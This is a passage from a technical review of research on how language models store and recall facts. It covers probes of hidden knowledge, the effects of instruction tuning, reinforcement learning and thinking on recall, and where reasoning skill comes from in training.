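Some scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. Another comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions and checked that these did not reveal the test answers.

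One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" only 1%. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. The model's own "True" judgments ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight, although the model had not produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

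The probe had a higher K than any of the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

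The hidden facts found this way explain only a minority of the models' failures. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, and the probe ranked the correct answer first in only about one in six of these cases. A better probe might find more hidden facts, but these are small models and may not have stored many of the remaining facts.

The probe also has an advantage over a person asking the question, because it examines the model's state after the model has read the correct answer. Reading "Volvo Buses" may help the model retrieve facts about the company's buses, as the options in a multiple-choice question can, so the probe tests something closer to recognition than to recall.

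### Whether the probes find knowledge

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, question how hidden such knowledge is. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time. But when one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, a probe had a 96% chance of scoring the valid one higher.

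The model's output probabilities did nearly as well, at 89%. "Yes" was always more likely than "no", but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as yes raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was less than one percentage point better than the output probabilities at ranking the conclusions. In this task, most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was visible in the output probabilities.

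That explanation doesn't easily apply to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and a bias towards "True" that affects all the answers to a question equally doesn't change their order. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with output probabilities, including the model's own judgments of each answer, and still found a gap.

Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as or better than probes did. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, the correct answers that no model had produced came from a database, so they may have differed in form from the sampled answers, and the probe could have used that difference. But the form of a name, such as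 a spouse's or a record label's, is a much weaker clue to correctness than an unfinished sentence, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, which most such studies lack. They searched the data for names that appeared exactly once and tested the models on multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54% and the 32-billion-parameter model 68%. The models may have ruled out some options using general knowledge, and the search could have missed mentions that referred to the same thing in other words. Even so, the scores suggest that a model can retain something useful from a single mention.

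A probe of the smaller model scored 84% on the same rare material, and Ye and colleagues interpret the difference from 54% as a failure to retrieve stored facts. This inference is weaker, and they themselves warn that the absolute values of the two measures are not directly comparable. Their probe measures how well the model's hidden states separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Those states might show that the model is unsure of an answer without containing the right one, so a high score doesn't mean the model has stored 84% of the facts. *Inside-Out* partly avoids this problem by comparing different answers to the same question, since general uncertainty about a question doesn't indicate which answer is right.

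## What instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and thinking do to recall

Instruction tuning often lowers a model's recall scores a little, reinforcement learning can raise them by 15 points, and thinking can raise them without further training. Pretraining alone therefore does not determine what a model can recall. The three views differ on what these changes mean. A model that scores lower after tuning may have lost some facts, or it may still hold them but produce them less readily.

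### Base models and their tuned versions

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 models on FACT-BENCH, a set of simple questions written from Wikidata entries. Every model got the same prompts and worked examples. With ten examples, almost every base model scored higher than the tuned model built on it. LLaMA 33B scored 48.9%, while Vicuna 33B, its tuned version, scored 44.0%. The base and tuned scores were 53.5% and 49.3% for Falcon 180B, and 40.8% and 27.2% for Mistral 7B.

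These scores count only answers that match the reference exactly, which penalises models that give wordy answers. When Yuan and colleagues also accepted longer answers that contained the reference, LLaMA 33B's lead shrank from about 5 points to 3, while Mistral 7B's lead was still 12 points.

The base models' advantage mostly disappears when the prompt contains no examples. On the looser measure, Mistral 7B then ties with its tuned version, and Falcon 40B scores 9 points lower than its tuned version. Base models are good at continuing lists of worked examples, so the same prompt may not suit base and tuned models equally well.

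In another experiment, they replaced the answers in the ten examples in the prompt with wrong ones of the same type, such as the wrong military branch for a naval officer. LLaMA 65B's score fell from 52.5% to 29.5%, although its parameters hadn't changed. Because the prompt can affect scores this much, a 4-point gap between two models is poor evidence that one of them has lost facts.

These models all date from 2023 or earlier. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report a similar result for newer ones. They entered a contest where models had to give every correct answer to questions about, for example, the area of a lake, the neighbours of a country or the city where someone died. Each response gets an F1 score between 0 and 1, and a blank response scores 1 if there is no correct answer, as when the person is still alive. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored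 0.684 and the tuned version 0.568.

In that comparison, the models differed in method as well as weights. The base model continued a list of finished sentences, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres". Khalil and Mourad sampled 64 to 256 continuations per question and kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model answered through its chat interface, with hints on how to approach each question, and then checked its candidate answers one by one.

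Khalil and Mourad also ran the base model's method on both versions of four models, which is a much better test. The table shows how much the tuned weights lowered the contest score and how often the right answer appeared at least once in a separate test. That test asked for 100 areas and took 8 to 12 samples for each wording of a question.

| Model | Cost of tuned weights | Right answer sampled, base | Right answer sampled, tuned |
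|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

For Gemma 3 27B, the weights account for about three quarters of the original difference. For Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2, the loss in recall is close to zero. The size of the loss seems to depend on how a developer tunes a model, and four models from two developers are too few to tell how common a large loss is.

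Khalil and Mourad infer from the fall from 95% to 69% that tuning made Gemma 3 27B forget facts, but a dozen samples can't establish this. An answer with a probability of 10% has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in twelve samples, while an answer with a probability of 1% has only an 11% chance. If tuning had pushed many correct answers from 10% down to 1%, most of them would be missing from the samples even though the model could still produce them.

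The losses also varied widely by type of fact. In the original comparison, the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.203 lower than the base model on areas and 0.156 lower on the seating capacities of venues, but only 0.012 lower on neighbouring countries. Every lake has an area, so the gap on areas can't arise because the base model is better at leaving answers blank. Web pages mention France's neighbours far more often than the area of a particular lake, which suggests that tuning mainly affects facts the model could barely recall.

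### Which facts become harder to recall

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tuned versions of each of two base models, question by question. One was the developer's own version. The other, a "student", was fine-tuned from the base model on 10,000 answers, including the thinking, that the developer's version had given to TriviaQA questions. Both versions answered 1,000 other TriviaQA questions ten times each, with thinking. A question counted as easy if the correct answer appeared in the thinking all ten times, hard if it never appeared, and medium otherwise.

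Of the 663 questions that were easy for the developer's version of Qwen3-14B, 635 were also easy for the student, 27 were medium and one was hard. One other question was hard for the developer's version but easy for the student. For Ministral 3 8B, the other model, one question was easy for the developer's version but hard for the student, and three were hard for the developer's version but easy for the student. In both models, facts that one version recalled reliably were almost never hard for the other.

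The medium questions were much less stable. Of the 190 that the developer's version of Qwen3-14B sometimes recalled, 51 were easy for the student and 9 were hard. The student was slightly more accurate overall, at 75.1% against 72.7%, almost entirely because the right answer appeared in its thinking more often. When the right answer did appear, both versions answered correctly 89% of the time.

Practice on TriviaQA questions doesn't seem to explain the student's lead. When Xi and colleagues gave the developer's version the same fine-tuning, it scored 72.9%, almost the same as before. Starting from the base model apparently preserved access to a few more facts. But the student is also a tuned model, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal facts that both kinds of tuning made unreachable.

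### Counting what each stage loses and gains

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF but gave only average exam scores. An average could stay the same even if the model lost many facts, as long as it gained as many others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts changes question by question, for nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sets of questions.

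They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before a training stage and wrong after it. Some of these changes come from guessing, so for multiple-choice questions they subtract

expected forgetting from guesses = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

where a is the accuracy before training, b is the accuracy after it and k is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, guessing alone would make 3% of the questions look forgotten.

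Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions). Forgetting was highest for questions about culture and general knowledge, while the answers to many mathematics questions went from wrong to right. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models forgot less.

The common explanation predicts roughly this pattern, in which application improves while recall stays flat or declines. But the measurements can't show that facts were lost from the parameters. Base models saw a few examples before each question, while tuned models saw none and thought before answering. Some tuned models also answered in the wrong format. For instance, models trained heavily on code sometimes gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues caution that when a model seems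 to have forgotten an answer, the test may have failed to elicit it.

Random sampling also inflates the count of forgotten facts, because a model can get a half-known fact right on one run and wrong on the next without having changed. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, this will happen 24% of the time. The correction for guessing doesn't remove this effect, because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random.

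Later stages of training can also improve factual answers. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct after each stage of its post-training. Training on pairs of better and worse answers increased the number of supported claims in its long answers, although the model also declined more requests. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. Neither stage was designed mainly to improve recall, so these results don't show how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning on factual questions.

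### Rewarding correct facts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm of the kind that trained Olmo 3 Think. It samples K answers to a question and reinforces those whose reward r is above the group's average. In the version used in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, the advantage of answer k is

Aₖ = rₖ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

The size of an answer's advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Suppose a model answers the iodine question eight times and says "8 days" only once. The average reward is 1/8, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of a rare correct answer.

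In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Zang and colleagues used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The models had to answer without thinking, and a larger model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The researchers removed every test question that asked for a fact also present in the training questions, so a model couldn't improve by memorising answers during training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

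| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The gains on Natural Questions are very large for training that supplied none of the tested facts. Bigger models also improved, with Qwen2.5 72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6%.

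Other kinds of training did less well than reinforcement learning on Natural Questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, 30.5% after training on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, and 36.7% after repeated fine-tuning on its own correct answers. But on PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning brought Llama to 29.5%, close to the 31.4% it reached with reinforcement learning. Most of the PopQA gain may therefore come from practice with that kind of question rather than from the use of rewards.

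The same model judged answers for both the rewards and the tests, so training could have taught the model to give wrong answers that the judge would accept. Yang and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand. The judge's verdicts matched the human ones on 89% of answers before training and 95% after, and it never accepted an answer that people rejected.

The models may also have learned which kind of answer the tests count as correct. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, many of which have more than one defensible answer, and training could teach a model which one the answer key is likely to contain. This can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on one set of questions also improved on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved. But it might explain part of the unusually large rise on Natural Questions.

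### Where the extra answers come from

Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then took the questions where a model's most likely answer was wrong and counted how many the model got right after training.

Training fixed about 52% of the questions whose correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% of those whose correct answer had appeared in at least 65. Even when the correct answer had never appeared, training fixed between 6% and 13%. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, but others may be facts that the model very rarely stated, since an answer with a probability of one in 200 is missing from 128 samples about half the time.

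The results for repeated sampling support this. After training, the models did as well on Natural Questions with one or two samples as they had before with 16 or 32. With 256 samples, most of the difference between the original and trained models was gone. The original models could usually produce the same correct answers, only much less often, so the training mainly raised the probability of answers they could already give.

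All three models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment began. If that tuning made some facts harder to recall, as it seems to have done in Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning may have partly reversed that effect. Researchers could measure how much by running the same reinforcement learning on a model that lost a lot of recall during instruction tuning and on one that lost none.

The researchers also tested which training questions helped most. They grouped questions by how often the original model had answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Questions the original model had never answered correctly produced 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 70% for those it had answered correctly 3 to 64 times and 31% for those it had answered correctly at least 65 times.

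This is surprising because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model gives. But training samples each question repeatedly, so an answer that didn't appear in 128 attempts may eventually appear, and GRPO then strongly reinforces it. Easy questions produce many groups in which every answer is right, and those groups provide no training signal.

The tested facts weren't in the training, so whatever the models learned from a question about one fact must have helped them retrieve others. Jang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using invented capitals, since practice answering questions about some countries helped a model answer questions about different ones.

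SimpleQA is the exception. Before training, the models answered only about 4% or 5% of its questions correctly, and none of the methods improved this by much. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of rewards, since there is almost nothing to reinforce if nearly every sampled answer is wrong. An equally simple explanation, consistent with the storage view, is that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't contain most of these facts. The experiment can't distinguish a missing fact from one that is stored but so hard to retrieve that the model never states it.

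### Reinforcement learning with thinking

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* describes a similar experiment at Columbia University in which the model was allowed to think. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
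| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA gain is too small to distinguish from chance. For these scores, a correct answer counted even if it appeared inside a longer phrase. When only an exact match counted, the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points instead of 10. Using exact match alone would therefore have made a lot of learning about format look like better recall.

The training made the model's thinking slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, but not visibly better. On questions that only the trained model got right, it often just stated the right answer sooner. Fine-tuning on the original model's own successful thinking gave a smaller gain, to 63.8% on TriviaQA.

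The researchers also found that, by default, reasoning models don't reason about facts as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The instruction didn't help on the MATH problems, perhaps because earlier training had already taught the model to reason through math problems. The effect is small, but it fits the idea that developers have trained models far more to reason than to recall facts.

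### Why thinking helps with a bare fact

Thinking doesn't change a model's parameters. If it leads to a correct answer, the parameters already stored either the fact itself or other information from which the model worked out or guessed the answer. This makes thinking a useful test of how much a direct answer misses.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with thinking on and off, using two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew as k increased towards 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

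The advantage from thinking grew with more samples, whereas the advantage from GRPO shrank. Thinking seems to reach some answers that direct sampling would hardly ever produce. But part of the growth could come from variety. A model that considers different candidates each time it thinks will give more varied answers, and a hundred varied guesses are more likely to include the right one. Variety wouldn't explain why accuracy on a single answer also rose.

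Thinking improves recall, but not mainly by breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step, and thinking didn't help more on the complex questions than on the simple ones. There were too few complex questions to rule out a modest difference.

To find out what does help, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

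One explanation is that every additional token gives the model more computation before it answers. Another is that the model works better in its thinking mode, whatever the text says. To separate these, Gekhman and colleagues also tried the filler sentence once, without repeating it. The model did consistently better with the long version, so the extra computation does help, though it may not account for the whole 5.6-point gain on SimpleQA Verified. On that test, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

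The content of the thinking helps too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted facts like these from the model's thinking, removed any statement that directly gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. These facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from thinking and worked much better than filler of the same length.

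The researchers compare this to how thinking of one concept can help a person remember related ones. But they removed the correct answer only where the text linked it to the question. If a list for another question still mentioned the right name in passing, the model only had to pick it out, which is easier than recalling it. The experiment therefore shows that related facts help, but it probably overstates how much they help the model recall an answer that isn't in the text.

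When the model answers only once, filler may provide most of the benefit of thinking. With its own thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, about 1.5 points above its scores with filler. The facts it recalls while thinking seem to matter more when it gets many attempts.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model that recalls related facts can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

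Much of this difference comes from the questions, since an obscure subject makes both the intermediate facts and the final answer harder to get right. The researchers still found a smaller effect when they compared samples for the same question. They plotted accuracy with false intermediate facts against accuracy with true ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no effect.

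Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because an earlier mistake about the subject could have led to both. Inserting a false fact into otherwise sound thinking would test this more directly. Whether or not they did, keeping only the samples whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, though this requires a way to check the facts.

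### How many stored facts thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues measured the effect of thinking on facts that they had already classed as encoded. They report that it recovered 40–65% of those that a model couldn't recall directly, and that it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

That range applies to the stronger models. The figures for each profile imply that thinking recovered 64% of such facts for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 21% for Gemma 3 27B and 4% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Unlike GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemma models were not trained to think and wrote out their steps only because they were prompted to. They may also have encoded the facts less strongly.

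The benchmark requires a model to pass all four closed-book questions about a fact, so the model may already have been able to answer two or three of the questions for some of the recovered facts. Li, who used a single question per fact, found a much smaller average benefit from thinking. Many of the models in that study may never have stored the most obscure facts, in which case thinking could not recover them.

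### Access and storage

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's access to stored facts can change, because their training included none of the tested facts and the original models could already produce most of the answers if sampled often enough. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining settles how well a model recalls facts. Thinking is further evidence against that claim, since it improves answers without changing the parameters.

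None of this shows that the amount of stored knowledge changed. Tuning could erase some facts, and the earlier experiments on fine-tuning with new facts show that facts can interfere with each other. But scores would also fall after instruction tuning if the model still stored the facts and had only become less likely to produce them. Testing how accurately a model completes the original article text before and after tuning would help to distinguish these explanations. If closed-book scores fell while these completions stayed as accurate, the model would still have the facts.

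A model probably has to store a fact before instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or thinking can make it easier to recall. This would explain why reinforcement learning barely changed the SimpleQA scores of models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, while thinking clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA Verified, where it already answered a fifth of the questions without thinking.

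## Where reasoning skill comes from and how much it depends on recall

According to the common explanation, a model also learns to apply facts in post-training, and this skill is separate from the facts. GPT-4's average exam score stayed about the same after RLHF, which is evidence against the first claim, but an average can't show where a skill came from. To find out, researchers have traced models' answers back to the pretraining text and trained small models on text they fully control.

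### Tracing answers to pretraining documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which pretraining documents make a model more likely to give a particular answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how the model's parameters would shift if one document counted for slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the answer's probability. Measuring a document's effect directly would mean retraining the model without it, which would take too much compute to repeat for millions of documents.

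An influence of 1 means that the document raises the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided this by the information in the answer:

influence per nat = estimated change in ln P(answer) / −ln P(answer)

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If a model gives an answer a probability of 5%, the answer contains about 3 nats, and a document with an influence of 0.3 scores 0.3/3, or 0.1. To check the method, the researchers deleted the documents it ranked highest from a model's fine-tuning data and trained the model again. Accuracy fell by significantly more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random.

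They then studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from easy kinds of mathematics that the model got right at least 80% of the time. Both models calculated the slopes of lines. The smaller one also did arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

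Each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents, but a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues also looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They found the answer to a reasoning question only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

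For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain a missing result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents for slope questions more often explained the method. For all 20 questions with the larger model and 16 with the smaller one, the top 100 included a formula or code for calculating a slope.

This is good evidence that pretraining teaches procedures as well as facts, at least for simple mathematics. The main weakness is the sample, which had only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text. If the models rely on rare documents for mathematics, the sample would miss most of them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents. The method also leaves out instruction tuning, which both models had been through,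 so it can't measure how much post-training contributed.

In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a smaller share of the total influence for factual questions than for reasoning questions. If facts come from a few specific documents, that share should be larger for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. Allen-Zhu and Li also found, in experiments with invented biographies, that storing facts takes many repetitions.

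### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

The models in that study could already solve the problems. Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve results on harder problems. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, coding and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run,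 training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@128 is already about 92%. If training raises its success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises by 78 points, but pass@128 can rise by less than 8. A model can therefore improve greatly in practice while its pass@128 stays flat. A fall in pass@128 is more worrying, because it means that training has left the model unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

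Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's working on the 25 grade-school problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They conclude that the untrained model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Similarly, reinforcement learning on factual questions mostly made the model more likely to recall answers it could already give.

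Even if they are right, other kinds of post-training can add reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Olmo 3 Think's instruction tuning is a form of distillation.

### Evidence for new skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented functions that change strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g writes it twice, then g(f("ab")) is "baba". The model first learned what each function does. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught it to solve combinations it had never seen, including some with more than two functions, while next-token training on the same data did not.

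In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions alone made the model very good at them but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that the results of Yue and colleagues hold only for tasks that the model can already do fairly well before reinforcement learning. If it can already solve nearly every problem within a few hundred attempts, pass@k has almost no room to rise.

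Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that a model could improve greatly without learning any new methods. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in which made-up symbols stood for the numbers. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards from the start or backwards from the end. A copy that learned only the forward method solved almost all of the first kind of puzzle but only 60–65% of the second. A copy that learned both methods solved about 80% overall, because it picked a method at random.

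Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles brought the copy with both methods to at least 95%, mainly by teaching it which method suited which puzzle. The copies with only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, but the model did learn in post-training when to use each method, which is a large part of applying knowledge.

The best evidence for new procedures comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They invented a language with rules for replacing a group of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". A small model learned the rules from long chains of single replacements, some of them in reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for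 all the steps the harder strings needed.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, but the researchers could check every step against the rules and found that the model increasingly used valid shortcuts.

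The token limit creates much of the difficulty here. With more room, the original model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time, although it solved only 10 of 16 problems that did fit within the limit. The training gave it a faster procedure built from rules it already knew. Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on how one defines a new skill, but the training did more than raise the probability of complete solutions that the model already produced.

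The study also suggests why reinforcement learning can do better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and three of the failures. Fine-tuning on the successes teaches the model the shortcut. Reinforcement learning also makes the failed attempts less likely, so one attempt makes the shortcut more likely and three make it less likely, each by the same amount. In the experiment, the fine-tuned model improved faster at first but then levelled off and kept using many invalid shortcuts.

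Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, by asking it to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels when given 16 attempts. Before this training, it rarely solved any of these problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that it had neither seen nor needed in training, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

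### Changing pretraining and reinforcement learning together

In most of these experiments, the researchers changed only the post-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both pre-training and post-training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

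On problems as short as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which is close to what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The gains were most consistent when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right about the tasks they tested.

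Zhang and colleagues also varied how often a particular setting appeared in pretraining. For example, most problems might be about zoo animals and very few about schoolteachers. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting, although the pretraining examples of it had only two. A little pretraining was enough because the model could reuse what it had learned in other settings. A model has much less to reuse when it learns an isolated fact, such as the half-life of iodine-131.

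*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on chess. The models learned from records of human games, then from worked analyses of puzzles, and finally from rewards for solving puzzles. Models that predicted moves in human games better after pretraining also solved puzzles better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

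On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These effects can cancel out in an average, which may be why Shen and colleagues found that pass@16 stayed nearly flat for their larger models even as pass@1 rose.

These results make it hard to attribute reasoning skill to a single phase of training. Pretraining teaches the basic steps and strongly affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can then make those steps reliable and sometimes combine them into longer procedures. Most of the models were tiny, and their tasks had exact rules, so the effects may be larger or smaller in models like GPT-6 Astra.

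### Learning to combine skills

The common explanation seems most accurate about combining skills, since a model can have each skill it needs and still fail when a problem requires several. *OMEGA*, a 2025 mathematics benchmark, reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but that the models mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

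Practice with combined problems does help. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes problems made by chaining ordinary ones so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models trained on chains of two also improved on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on these after training with chains, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

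How well skills combine also depends on the task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that separately learned coding skills did combine, perhaps because a program can join two modules without a new idea. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on combining given numbers to reach a target number. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers and new forms of arithmetic expression, but they remained weak on some lopsided expressions.

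Both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* also found scores near zero on problems that required a completely different approach. Those results are from 2025 and provide little evidence about the limits of current models, which now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

### How a model retrieves a fact while reasoning

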